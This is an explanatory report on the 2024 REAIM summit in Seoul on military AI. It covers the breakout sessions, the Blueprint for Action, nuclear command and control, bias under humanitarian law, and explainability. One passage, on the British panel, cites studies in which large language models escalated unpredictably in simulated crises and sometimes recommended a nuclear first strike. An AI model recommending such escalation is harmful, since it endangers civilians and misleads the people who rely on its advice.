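# The breakout sessions at the 2024 Seoul summit on responsible military AI (REAIM)

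## What were the breakout sessions, and who ran them?

REAIM, short for Responsible AI in the Military Domain, is a series of international summits on how armed forces develop and use artificial intelligence. Governments, companies, universities, research institutes and civil society groups take part. The second summit took place in Seoul on 9 and 10 September 2024. It had three plenaries and 47 breakout sessions. The breakout sessions were thematic meetings that ran in parallel, and outside organisations or governments organised them. At the close of the summit, 61 states endorsed the Blueprint for Action, a non-binding document of 20 paragraphs.

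The Netherlands and South Korea began the REAIM summits in The Hague in 2023. States had been discussing lethal autonomous weapons since 2016 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, an arms-control treaty. The two governments wanted a wider conversation about military AI, according to *The REAIM "Blueprint for Action" Needs Skin in the Game* (2025), a commentary from the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) in Singapore. The first summit issued a non-binding Call to Action, which more than 50 states endorsed. RSIS describes it as very broad and mostly an encouragement to keep talking and involve more parties.

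The Dutch government used the same summit to launch the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (GC REAIM), a body of commissioners and experts set up to advise on norms. The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), a Dutch research institute, acts as its secretariat at the request of the Dutch foreign ministry, according to HCSS's account of the Seoul summit (2024). The commission had not yet reported when the Seoul summit met. It stayed in the city afterwards for a regional meeting that included a symposium on 12 September (HCSS, *GC REAIM Regional Meeting Seoul, South Korea*, 2024), and published its final report, *Responsible by Design* (2025), a year later.

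Five regional consultations preceded the Seoul summit. *The Global Kaleidoscope of Military AI Governance* (Afina, 2024) lists them as Singapore in February 2024, Istanbul in May, an online meeting for Europe and North America a week later, and Nairobi and Santiago in June. Before each of the four in-person meetings, the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation, ran a one-day forecasting exercise on problems such as buying AI surveillance systems from abroad or making urgent military decisions in a tense situation. States then presented their national views on topics including the application of international humanitarian law. The meetings were for states, but experts from research institutes and GC REAIM also attended. Afina, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), was at all five.

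At the start of August, the summit's hosts were South Korea, the Netherlands and Singapore, according to the South Korean Foreign Ministry's *Briefing Held for Diplomatic Corps in Korea* (2024). Kenya and the United Kingdom joined them before the opening. The Foreign Ministry's *The Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024 Opening Session* (2024) reports more than 2,000 registrations and delegations from over 90 countries. The South Korean Defense Ministry's *The military application of AI is a double-edged sword... requiring global cooperation* (2024) reports attendance by about 1,000 government officials from 90 countries. Russia was not invited, according to The Korea Times' *Global summit in Seoul calls for guardrails for military use of AI* (2024).

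### The programme

Each plenary opened a theme with a panel of invited speakers, and participants then split into breakouts on the same theme. South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes the three themes in *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024). The first plenary covered the effects of AI on conflict and on the spread of weapons of mass destruction, the second covered how to turn general principles into concrete measures, and the third covered future governance and international cooperation.

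The defence ministry reported 13 small-group meetings after the first plenary and 21 after the second. The official total is 47, which leaves 13 for the third.

| Plenary theme | Day | Breakouts that followed | Matching part of the Blueprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implications of AI for international peace and security | 9 September | 13 | Paragraphs 1 to 6 |
| Implementing responsible applications of AI | 9 September | 21 | Paragraphs 7 to 12 |
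| Future governance of AI in the military domain | 10 September | 13 (by subtraction) | Paragraphs 13 to 20 |

The sessions in a round ran concurrently, so a small delegation could follow only a fraction of them.

On the second day, heads of delegation had a working lunch with the plenary speakers. Representatives of more than 90 states then gave their national positions at a ministerial roundtable. The Blueprint was open for endorsement at the closing session that followed.

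South Korea's foreign minister, Cho Tae-yul, opened the summit by thanking "62 organizations contributing to 47 breakout sessions" (Cho, 2024, *Opening Remarks by H.E. Cho Tae-yul*). He repeated the number of sessions the next day (Cho, 2024, *Closing Remarks by H.E. Cho Tae-yul*). Song gives 46 in an Asia Business Daily column, *Achievements and Challenges of the REAIM High-Level Summit*, without explaining the difference. The safer number is 47, because the minister still used it after the sessions were over.

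### The Blueprint and its drafting

The Blueprint is a political declaration. Nearly every paragraph begins with a verb like "affirm", "recognize" or "stress" (REAIM, 2024). The states "commit" only to further discussion, cooperation on capacity-building and continued dialogue. The Blueprint sets no deadlines and provides for no body to monitor the states.

Even so, officials presented the blueprint as a step up from the Call to Action. According to Lee's Reuters report, *Sixty countries endorse 'blueprint' for AI use in military; China opts out*, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said it laid out what kind of risk assessments should be made. That description is generous, since paragraph 11 encourages "appropriate risk reduction measures" without specifying which ones are appropriate. In an earlier version of the Reuters report, published by Dawn as *South Korea summit announces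 'blueprint' for using AI in military* (2024), South Korean officials said the document covers much the same ground as existing principles, such as the US government's declaration on military AI.

The dates suggest that most of the work on the Blueprint was done before the breakout sessions began, although Cho's closing speech called it "the combined wisdom of governments, academia, industry and civil society". On 1 August the organisers briefed diplomats from around 90 countries on a tentative programme and the summit's "deliverables". The titles of the three plenaries were already public that day, and they match the headings of the Blueprint's three parts nearly word for word. Before the sessions, the hosts had either built the programme around a draft or written the draft to fit the programme.

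The best evidence on the drafting is UNIDIR's *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (2026), a summary of the 2025 regional consultations. It reports that a few states had joined online consultations on the draft before the Seoul summit and appreciated the chance, while a few others said they first saw the text at the summit. Several wanted future hosts to circulate the first draft much earlier, because endorsement at home can take many steps and several levels of clearance. Needing this clearance from ministries also makes a text hard to change on the last afternoon of a summit.

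By the first day of the summit, Asia Business Daily's *Military Use of AI is a Double-Edged Sword"… Opening of REAIM Conference* (2024) had reported that the Blueprint was due for adoption on the 10th and described what sort of document it was. The third round of breakouts, on governance, had not yet begun. The wording could still have changed after that report, and neither ministry's account of the summit gives the date on which the hosts finalized the text.

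Those accounts also don't mention rapporteurs, session summaries or any other way for the breakouts to reach the drafters. A few organisers may have had influence by other means. A government that ran a session could comment as a state, if it was among those consulted. UNIDIR's staff spoke in several breakouts, and UNIDIR (2026) reports that it advised successive host governments, including South Korea's, but does not say whether that advice covered the Blueprint. GC REAIM's commissioners led the table discussions at the lunch for heads of delegation, but that was only hours before the closing session. These institutions had standing relationships, and there is no public evidence that a university that had only organised a panel had a similar opportunity. Cho's phrase fits the months of consultation before the summit better than the 47 sessions.

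The finished Blueprint invites states to "join" and welcomes companies, universities and civil society groups to "support and associate with" it.

### The organisers

With 62 organisations and 47 sessions, some sessions must have had more than one organiser. For example, the Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs, a New York non-profit, and an Oxford University institute on ethics, law and armed conflict co-hosted a panel on putting principles into practice. Carnegie Council's *From Principles to Action* (2024), by the panel's moderator, Brianna Rosen, describes the panel as the first in a planned series of workshops.

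The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, a research institute, ran "Deterring or Spiraling?", a session on emerging technologies and strategic stability (when nuclear-armed rivals have little reason to strike first). One of its analysts moderated. The institute is also the secretariat for GC REAIM, which organised three more sessions, one each on wider security concerns about weaponised AI, AI technologies within international law, and the current state of AI governance.

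The university session with the fullest public description is "Realities of Algorithmic Warfare: Innovation, Impact, Regulation". Utrecht University's *Contesting Governance RAW project at the REAIM Summit 2024* (2024) announced ten speakers in three short panels over an hour and a half on the first morning. The panels were to cover, in order, how militaries build AI systems and train their operators, how the systems' use affects civilians, and the law. The organisers also planned audience questions and video contributions, and people not registered for the summit could follow online.

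It is less clear which sessions governments ran. Song writes that foreign ministries and militaries took part directly in the small-group meetings. One session, which compared how Australia and France carry out legal reviews of weapons and AI-enabled capabilities, probably had government backing, but HCSS lists no organiser for it.

### Industry and the exhibition

Mike Baylor, chief digital and AI officer of the American arms maker Lockheed Martin, spoke in the first plenary. According to The Korea Times, he wanted manufacturers, policymakers and users to set limits together and warned that it was hard for regulation to keep up with the technology. Technical people had more time to speak in two special sessions called REAIM Talks. In the first, speakers from industry and academia explained what policymakers should understand about AI. In the second, engineers discussed how to build policy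 requirements into systems.

Industry was most visible in the lobby of the Lotte Hotel, where Korean firms and a state agency exhibited for both days. At the three main booths, the shipbuilder HD Hyundai covered the sea, Korea Aerospace Industries the air, and the government's Agency for Defense Development the land. HD Hyundai brought a model of Tenebris, an unmanned surface vessel 17 metres long with a light displacement of 14 tons, which it was developing with the American software company Palantir. Asia Business Daily's *HD Hyundai Showcases AI Unmanned Vessel 'Tenevriseu' at REAIM Senior-Level Meeting* (2024) describes it as a vessel for stealthy reconnaissance near enemy lines, with completion planned for 2026. Palantir's AI platform was to supply the "mission autonomy", and visitors could watch a virtual-reality demonstration of a future battlefield command program built around the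 vessel.

Alexi Drew, technology policy adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, objected to the contrast. Drew told the Carnegie Council that experts at the summit were measuring progress on governance in years, while just outside the doors "companies are actively selling the very systems" that needed rules. The foreign ministry itself wrote that the companies used the exhibition to promote their products to visitors from around the world, as well as to learn about responsible use. "Selling" may still be a little strong, since the boat on display was a scale model of one not yet finished, and there are no reports of contracts signed in the lobby. Drew was mainly objecting to the timetable, because a vessel due in 2026 would be ready before slow negotiations over norms had got very far. At the same summit, the UNIDIR official Giacomo Persi Paoli defended a slow pace on the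 ground that many countries would otherwise stay away.

### The youth event

A separate youth programme for people aged 19 to 34 ran on 10 September at another hotel, the Westin Josun. REAIM Summit 2024 Preparatory Team's *2024 REAIM 고위급회의 청년 부대행사 기본계획* (2024), the plan for the day, lists three activities. Korean youth envoys for disarmament would present policy proposals to a panel of experts. The UN's disarmament office would then give prizes for science fiction and web comics set in 2145, the UN's 200th year. In the afternoon, groups of five would work through a tabletop exercise on ethical dilemmas, first in developing a military AI system and then in using it in battle.

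Song links this exercise to the last paragraph of the Blueprint, which calls for "meaningful engagement with the youth". The hosts' decision to hold a youth event may have shaped that line, but the discussion itself is very unlikely to have, because the exercise was due to finish at three o'clock on the day the Blueprint was endorsed.

### The state of the record

Neither ministry listed the 47 sessions in its reports on the summit or said where to find recordings. The Utrecht session had an online stream, and the university promised to follow it with a written report.

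The longest public list is the HCSS recap, which names 27 sessions, with nine from the first round, eleven from the second and seven from the third. It includes only sessions in which a GC REAIM commissioner or expert took part, so the 27 can't be treated as a representative sample. The other 20 may include more of the industry or Korean-language sessions, for instance. The Korea Times mentions sessions on bias, regional perspectives and cybersecurity, but all three subjects are on the HCSS list.

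Even for the 27, the recap gives mostly titles and names. It identifies the organisers of five sessions and summarises the discussion at only one, the Utrecht session, where it names six of the ten announced speakers. The Carnegie Council article, written by the chair of a second session, gives a proper account of it. HCSS gives only a title and one or more panellists for the session on AI in nuclear command and for most of those on law and testing. Titles indicate what the organisers meant to discuss, and an advance notice like Utrecht's adds who they expected to speak. What people said is public only where someone wrote an account afterwards, usually an organiser or one of their own panellists.

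## What did the sessions say about nuclear command and escalation?

At least five of the 47 sessions dealt with nuclear weapons, escalation between rival states or new weapons of mass destruction. Only one of these, run by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, a Swiss foundation, has a full written summary. There is a video of the British government's panel on strategic risk, and a panellist described the discussion in a podcast. The record of the session on nuclear command itself is little more than a list of questions.

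### Where AI could enter nuclear command

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the set of people, sensors, networks and procedures a state uses to detect a nuclear attack, decide how to respond and order its forces to act. For early warning, satellites detect the heat of a missile launch and radars track whatever is in flight. Officers then judge whether the attack is real, how large it is and where it is heading, and they brief the national leader on the options. If the leader decides to use nuclear weapons, the coded order goes out over several separate links, and crews check that it is authentic before they launch. A long-range missile takes about half an hour to fly between continents, so everyone involved has only minutes to do their part.

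AI could be used at each of these stages. NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear dangers, lists early warning, communications, decision support and automated retaliation. In early warning, AI could help officers identify the type of attack more quickly. In communications, it could monitor the network's health throughout a crisis. NTI considers such security and resilience work one of the most likely uses. In decision support, AI could analyse the situation and propose options to commanders. Automated retaliation would let a machine launch without waiting for a person, and it is hard to find anyone who defends it in public.

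Rautenbach (2022), in *On Integrating Artificial Intelligence With Nuclear Control*, points out that automation in nuclear command is decades old. The newer question is about machine learning, in which a system learns patterns from data instead of following rules an engineer wrote. Rautenbach thinks machine learning could reduce human error and bias in a crisis, but warns that its limitations could also raise the chance of nuclear use "subtly and without warning".

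Some of this is already happening, at least in the United States. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, called AI and machine learning "integral" to its mission because they help interpret vast streams of data. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, quoted the remark in his speech *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). The remark doesn't show which systems use AI, or whether any of them feed into early warning.

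### The session on AI in NC3

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, ran the session on AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) on 9 September. Its chief executive, Philip Reiner, moderated. The four panellists were Madeline Mortelmans of the US Defense Department, Giacomo Persi Paoli of UNIDIR, Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Anthony Bak of Palantir. Mortelmans was the only official on the panel from a nuclear-armed state.

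The institute's notice, *Artificial Intelligence Integration in NC3* (2024), names several benefits. AI could process large amounts of data quickly, give decision-makers recommendations in real time, improve early warning, help to adapt targeting and shorten response times. The dangers get less detail: AI would bring vulnerabilities that could upset the balance between nuclear powers and make nuclear conflict more likely. The panel had five questions to discuss:

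- How does AI affect nuclear deterrence and strategic stability?
- How does it affect decisions about nuclear weapons?
- What would it do to the time available for those decisions?
- Could a lack of standards for adopting AI lead to misunderstanding, miscalculation and accidental escalation?
- Will nuclear-armed states be able to resist integrating AI further and faster?

The notice doesn't give the answers, and there appears to be no public recording or panellist's account of the session.

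The question about time is probably the hardest, because speed is also listed as a benefit. Faster analysis could give a leader more minutes to think. But if a rival also has faster systems, commanders may feel they have to use those minutes to act. The European Leadership Network's *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* (2025) argues more generally that the benefits and risks are heavily interconnected, since both follow from the same technical features.

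*AI and nuclear command control and communications P5 perspectives* (2024), a study of the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers, describes states that know the pitfalls but may still race to adopt unproven systems for fear of falling behind. Persi Paoli sounded a little more hopeful at a separate youth forum, where, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, he granted that states could easily avoid integrating AI into NC3. He also thought that people had generally underestimated how fast AI was developing.

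The institute's *AI NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (2023), sponsored by the US State Department, had examined the risks to strategic stability and proposed technical safeguards and confidence-building measures. Reiner's panel may have covered the same topics.

### The British panel on strategic risk

Britain's foreign and defence ministries sponsored a panel on the strategic risks of military AI. Brianna Rosen, who also moderated the Carnegie Council's panel, spoke on it and described the discussion that week in Just Security's *Strategic Risks of AI and Recapping the 2024 REAIM Summit* (2024), a podcast from an American law and policy journal. Her account does not always separate what the panel discussed from her own views. The video is on the journal's YouTube channel, according to Just Security's *Rethinking Responsible Use of Military AI* (2024).

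Rosen distinguished three ways AI can affect escalation. It can change the balance of power between rivals, which may fuel a conflict. It can make a crisis more uncertain and unpredictable. It can also cause escalation directly, through an AI arms race or by triggering the use of nuclear weapons. She warned against conflating them, because AI's effect depends heavily on the case.

Rosen spoke most about uncertainty. An AI warning system might be unable to distinguish a state that is showing resolve from one that is deliberately escalating. She also cited studies in which large language models, the technology behind chatbots, escalated unpredictably in simulated crises and sometimes recommended a nuclear first strike. These results are a reason not to give such models authority over weapons, but they are weaker evidence about early-warning software, which does a different job.

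Better prediction might strengthen deterrence if each side can foresee the other's plans and knows that its own are visible. But Rosen also worried that a government might instead strike first, and claim self-defence months before the attack it expected. She thought such a government would say it was acting on intelligence, even if the intelligence was only an AI system's prediction.

AI also makes it harder to attribute an attack. A state could deny responsibility by claiming that someone else had manipulated its AI system or poisoned the data. The victim would then have to decide how to respond, and against whom, without escalating the conflict. Rosen suggested that governments and companies work together to secure advanced systems against cyberattacks, which would make the excuse less believable. She admitted that there was "no really good answer".

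The panel's other military concern was whether allies could still operate together. Rosen recalled that the United States and its European partners had interpreted international law differently during the war on terror, which had sometimes impeded joint operations. She expected the same problem with AI unless allies agreed on rules of engagement and on how the law applies to particular uses. She had seen no long-term planning for this.

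In March 2024 the two ministries commissioned a short scoping study from RAND Europe, a research institute, because most existing research dealt with tactical uses of AI or with non-military topics. RAND published Black, Eken and colleagues' *Strategic competition in the age of AI* (2024) three days before the summit. Rosen doesn't mention the study, but she made the same complaint about the debate, which she thought had concentrated on autonomous weapons and neglected global security.

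Black and colleagues were more guarded about the dangers than the panel seems to have been. One of their main findings was "deep uncertainty" about the effects of AI. They identified priorities for urgent action but advised the government to reorder them as evidence improved. They wrote that how quickly and how well states adapted would determine whether a given issue became a risk or an opportunity. The ministries planned further work to inform Britain's international strategy.

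### AI combined with biology and neurotechnology

The Geneva Centre's session started from the idea that people who look at AI alone will miss some of the danger. Its summary, *Impacts of AI Technological Convergence on International Security* (2024), describes how AI is merging with synthetic biology (the engineering of organisms) and neurotechnology (which records or alters brain activity). The combined systems are harder to understand and predict than their parts, and some could produce new weapons of mass destruction.

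The most concrete argument was that new laboratory tools, combined with predictive AI, reduce the expertise needed to engineer a dangerous pathogen. Even a clumsy attempt could have large consequences, because a pathogen can keep evolving after release. The panel judged existing biosecurity rules inadequate and wanted countries to cooperate on detecting threats.

The discussion of neurotechnology was more speculative. The panel expected wider use of devices that read or manipulate the brain, and feared that attackers would hack them. Some companies already use such devices to monitor employees' performance or emotional state. The panel thought it was too early to regulate the field and proposed a large collaborative research centre, modelled on the European physics laboratory CERN, to encourage responsible development and give countries a fair share in the work.

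Arms control is difficult for AI, synthetic biology and neurotechnology because they are not weapons in themselves, which makes a conventional ban a poor fit. They also have no forum of their own. The panel suggested adding science and technology reviews to existing treaties, such as the Biological Weapons Convention, or setting up a group of scientific experts to make recommendations.

The summary closes with a list of unresolved problems:

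- uncertainty about what AI can and can't do
- misuse and hacking of neurotechnology
- biosecurity risks
- weak governance and a lack of regulation
- the difficulty of coordinating countries
- the missing forum

The complaint about a lack of regulation is hard to reconcile with the advice that neurotechnology isn't ready to be regulated. Nobody seems to have asked the panel about this, since the only recorded audience comment is a reminder that effective governance matters. The moderator and all four panellists worked for the Geneva Centre or held its fellowships, so the session is better evidence of one institution's thinking than of agreement at the summit.

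The document has fixed headings and printed prompts, including one asking for photos and polls, so the summit's organisers very probably sent a standard form to everyone who ran a session. If so, they may hold a much fuller record of the 47 sessions than they have published.

HCSS names only the speakers for two other sessions on international security. Tim Sweijs spoke in HCSS's own session, "Deterring or Spiraling?", and the commissioners Yi Zeng and Jimena Viveros spoke in GC REAIM's session on weaponised AI.

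### Paragraphs 1 to 6 of the Blueprint

The first part of the Blueprint opens by affirming that military AI should not undermine peace and stability. Its other five paragraphs cover benefits, risks, the uses that deserve most attention, weapons of mass destruction, and controls on who can acquire the technology. They mention some of the topics the sessions discussed, mostly as brief entries in lists.

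| Concern | Session | Paragraphs 1 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Human control over nuclear use | NC3 | Paragraph 5 |
| Escalation and miscalculation | NC3, British panel | Paragraph 3 |
| Arms races and easier resort to force | British panel | Paragraph 3 |
| AI-assisted pathogens | Geneva Centre | Paragraph 5, under weapons of mass destruction in general |
| Less time for decisions | NC3, British panel | Not mentioned |
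| Attribution of attacks | British panel | Not mentioned |
| Allies operating together | British panel | Not mentioned |
| Neurotechnology | Geneva Centre | Not mentioned |
| Treaty reviews or an expert group | Geneva Centre | Not mentioned |

The most surprising omission is in paragraph 4, which leaves NC3 and early warning off its list of "high impact applications" that deserve particular attention from policymakers. The list includes AI-enabled weapons, decision support for combat operations, and AI in cyber, electronic and information operations, though only as possible examples.

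In paragraph 6, the states called for strong controls to keep "irresponsible actors" from acquiring harmful military AI, but added that these controls should not undermine fair access to civilian AI. That condition is reasonable for most technologies but harder to meet in biology, where the Geneva panel worried that ordinary research tools could help someone make a weapon.

Paragraph 2 covers benefits that are largely missing from the accounts of these sessions, such as protecting civilians, supporting peacekeeping and verifying arms-control agreements.

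### The nuclear clause

The Blueprint's only provision on the use of nuclear weapons is in paragraph 5, where the endorsing states called it "especially crucial" to maintain human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment".

"Executing" covers sending the order and launching the weapon. "Informing" extends the clause to the warnings and advice a leader receives beforehand. A rule that covered only the final decision would not address a president who orders a strike after a false alarm from an AI system, because a human still made that decision.

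Under the clause, a state could use AI in NC3 to sort radar data or suggest options, provided that people controlled the critical steps and took part in them. The Blueprint doesn't define "critical" or specify how much involvement is enough, and each nuclear power can judge its own compliance. Routine work, such as predicting when equipment will need repair, probably falls outside the clause.

Some news coverage left out these distinctions. AFP's *Humans not AI should control nuclear weapons* (2024) quoted the clause but replaced the words about informing and executing decisions with an ellipsis. GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024) described a promise to keep nuclear weapons "solely in human control". The clause doesn't include the word "solely", which suggests a ban that the states did not agree to.

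The clause probably did not come from the breakout sessions. A UN resolution adopted a year later attributes almost identical wording to France and the United Kingdom as their "long-standing policy", so endorsing paragraph 5 required no change in policy from at least those two governments.

### Nuclear commitments since the summit

China did not endorse the Blueprint. Two months later, on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their statement was narrower than paragraph 5 of the Blueprint, covering only the decision, not the information behind it. But it committed China, at least politically, to a principle the White House had earlier accused it of refusing to accept.

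In early December, experts from China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States met in Geneva to discuss AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). They welcomed both the Blueprint and the Biden-Xi statement. The meeting's two convenors published accounts that differ on important points. According to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *High-level Roundtable on the Interface Between Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command* (2025), the experts said that neural networks, the basis of most modern AI, should not be used in any military system, especially a nuclear one. The Strategic Foresight Group's *Roundtable on AI-NC3 Interface* (2024) allows for probabilistic AI in threat detection if there is a second source to compare it with. The Geneva Centre calls transparency critical, while the Strategic Foresight Group considers it ideal but impractical in the short term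 because states could not verify one another's claims.

The Geneva Centre notes that its summary isn't a consensus text, which may explain the differences. The practical suggestions include audits of AI systems in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), a channel for communicating quickly if one malfunctions, and joint guidelines against systems that could automatically launch a pre-emptive strike based on a prediction.

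UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), demands human control and oversight of NC3 systems, including those that use AI. It also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies confirming that such systems will not initiate decisions on nuclear use autonomously. Like the Blueprint, the resolution accepts that AI may be part of NC3. It goes further by covering NC3 systems as a whole and asking governments to explain how they will put human control into practice.

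The Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). Six nuclear-armed states voted against it (the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea), and China abstained. In *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, Mennesson and Harjani (2026) call it unsurprising that no nuclear-weapon state voted in favour.

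Britain and France therefore opposed a resolution that took note of their own policy. Its wider scope and its request to publish doctrine are likely reasons. The United States had hardened its position more generally. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that it also voted against a broader resolution on military AI, after supporting a similar one in 2024, and warned that the resolution could lead to "centralized control over a critical technology".

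The United States and China returned to the subject in November 2026. After Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The reported agreement covers far more than nuclear weapons, but being "involved" in a decision is a lower standard than controlling it. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

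On 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control, warning that AI in command and early-warning systems could increase nuclear risks. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

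## What did the sessions say about lawful use and human responsibility?

At least eight sessions dealt with how armed forces can use AI within the law and who is responsible for the results. For all of these except Utrecht University's session, the best sources are what the organisers and panellists wrote before and after the summit. Those texts are good evidence of their views but weaker evidence of what they said at the sessions.

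### Bias

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the German foreign office ran the session on bias. SIPRI researcher Laura Bruun moderated, and the panellists included the legal researcher Marta Bo and Ariel Conn, a GC REAIM expert. SIPRI said people had largely overlooked how bias could affect compliance with international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict.

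Blanchard and Bruun (2024) tried to define "bias" in *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence*, which the same ministry funded. In a neutral sense, any system that works better in some conditions is biased, like a self-driving car trained in London that drives best in London. States that raise the issue usually use the word more narrowly, to mean that a system performs unjustifiably differently depending on people's race, gender, class or similar traits. The paper came out in December, but its interviews date from August 2024, so Bruun probably had much of this material when she moderated in Seoul.

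Bias can enter a system through its training data, which reflect the society they come from. If the internet has more pictures of dark-skinned terrorists than white ones, a system trained on those pictures may be quicker to identify black people as threats. Developers add their own assumptions when they choose proxies, or indirect signs of things the system can't measure, such as using raised arms as a sign of surrender. A system can also become biased after it enters service, because war changes the population. The share of people with disabilities can rise from about 16 per cent in peacetime to as much as 30 per cent during a conflict.

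Three rules of international humanitarian law (IHL) matter most here. The rule of distinction allows armed forces to direct attacks only at fighters and military objects. The rule of proportionality forbids attacks if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The rule on precautions requires armed forces to take constant care to spare civilians and to do everything feasible to check that a target is military.

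A biased system can lead its users to break all three. *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* (Bruun and Bo, 2025) describes a system whose programmers treated prepaid phone cards as a sign of the enemy, although migrant workers in the area also used them. Users who acted on its output could attack civilians. A system whose training data include few people in wheelchairs may also fail to count civilians in wheelchairs when it estimates who is near a target, and the commander will then underestimate the harm.

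However, a wrong output isn't automatically a breach of the law. According to SIPRI's *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (2025), also by Bruun and Bo, much depends on whether someone could or should have foreseen the bias. Negligence may be enough to break the rule on precautions. Experts disagree about how specific a target profile has to be. Some think overly general profiles are hard to reconcile with the principle of distinction, while others think the law leaves armed forces broad discretion. It is also unclear whether IHL's ban on discriminatory treatment, which protects prisoners, for example, applies to the choice of targets.

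More representative data would reduce errors, but collecting it means more surveillance of local people. Most of the experts SIPRI consulted wanted to keep AI-enabled autonomous weapons out of populated areas and restrict them to objects that are military by nature, such as weapons stores. SIPRI invited only 15 experts to the workshop behind the report, held in Stockholm in February 2025, but the group was varied. SIPRI lists the Red Cross, Palantir, OpenAI and governments among the participants.

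SIPRI and Germany took the report to a UN side event that October. Acheson (2025) argued there, in *Presentation on the Legal and Humanitarian Implications of Bias in Military AI*, that AI copies human bias and also amplifies it.

### Lessons from the autonomous weapons debate

On the second day, SIPRI and the Swiss government held a session on what the long diplomatic debate on autonomous weapons could teach people concerned about AI in military decisions. Vincent Boulanin of SIPRI moderated, and the panel included Dustin Lewis of Harvard Law School and Missy Cummings, a GC REAIM commissioner. The room was full, and Switzerland's state secretary for security policy, Markus Mäder, was in the audience.

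Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action, while a decision support system leaves that choice to people. The closest published work to the session is *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), which Switzerland funded with Sweden and the Netherlands.

They think the central idea of the weapons debate carries over: people must be able to reasonably foresee and control what a system does. They also think the worry about accountability carries over, since engineers may not be able to explain an output and many people share in producing it. Measures such as audit trails would help with both kinds of system.

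Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems need different safeguards during use. The user of an autonomous weapon makes the legal judgement before switching it on, and the danger is that the situation changes afterwards. Users can limit where the weapon operates, for how long and against what, or keep a way to shut it down. Decision support keeps a person involved throughout, but that person may stop thinking. People tend to trust a machine's output over their own judgement (automation bias), and they have less chance to correct it when recommendations arrive quickly. In the worst case, the operator approves everything and the system becomes an autonomous weapon in practice.

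Blanchard and Bruun discuss Habsora, a system Israel reportedly used in Gaza to recommend targets. A person formally authorises each strike, but the system is reportedly geared towards moving quickly from recommendation to attack. A single system can also move between the two categories. The American Patriot missile system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage, and an automatic mode, in which it engages by itself.

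Blanchard and Bruun offer diplomats three options: add decision support to the talks on autonomous weapons, start a separate process, or do nothing specific. They consider all three defensible and leave the choice to political will, which gives little guidance to a government that has to choose.

### Explainability

The Asser Institute, a Dutch research centre for international law, organised "Beyond the Black Box" on the first day. Marta Bo moderated. The speakers were Zena Assaad, an engineering lecturer and fellow of the Australian Army's research centre; Tom Hong, a military lawyer with the US Eighth Army in South Korea; the philosopher Nathan Wood; and Taylor Woodcock, a researcher in international law. The Asser Institute's *Breakout Session at REAIM 2024* (2024) set them three questions, in substance:

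- Does military AI have to be explainable for operational, legal or ethical reasons, and if so, why?
- How can people achieve enough explainability throughout a system's development and use?
- What follows for the governance of responsible military AI?

In a second notice, the Asser Institute (2024) describes explainability as the ability to describe a system's internal mechanisms in a way humans understand, and notes that some people doubt its value for military AI. The organisers also wanted systems to be "comprehensible and usable by military personnel under operational conditions", which is a different requirement. An engineer may be able to work out in a week how each input affected an output, but that analysis may not help a soldier who has a few minutes and needs to know what a recommendation is based on and when to distrust it.

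The law seems closer to the soldier's needs. *Principles of Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence and Applicable International Law* (Liivoja, 2025) points out that IHL doesn't require a combatant to understand the physics of projectiles. But nobody can take constant care to spare civilians without knowing what a system can and can't do. On this view, a thoroughly tested system with well-understood limits might be lawful even if its inner workings remained obscure.

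That answer is reasonable for the moment of attack but less satisfactory afterwards, when investigators want to know why a strike went wrong. Some technical experts told SIPRI that nobody can adequately audit military systems based on machine learning. Woodcock concluded that current decision-support systems can't make the contextual value judgements that proportionality requires, and better explanations wouldn't solve that problem.

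Terms including explainability, trust and human control were still contested in 2026. UNODA (2026) reports that more than 160 people attended an event on what these terms mean in practice, and that Assaad was on the panel.

### An invented example

Suppose an army is fighting insurgents who don't wear uniforms. Its software recommends targeting a building at the edge of a town as a temporary command post, with a confidence score of 84 per cent. The main signs are a dozen prepaid phones that are there every evening and drone footage of men arriving in groups. The software estimates that two civilians live in the building, which is actually a hostel for 40 migrant farm workers.

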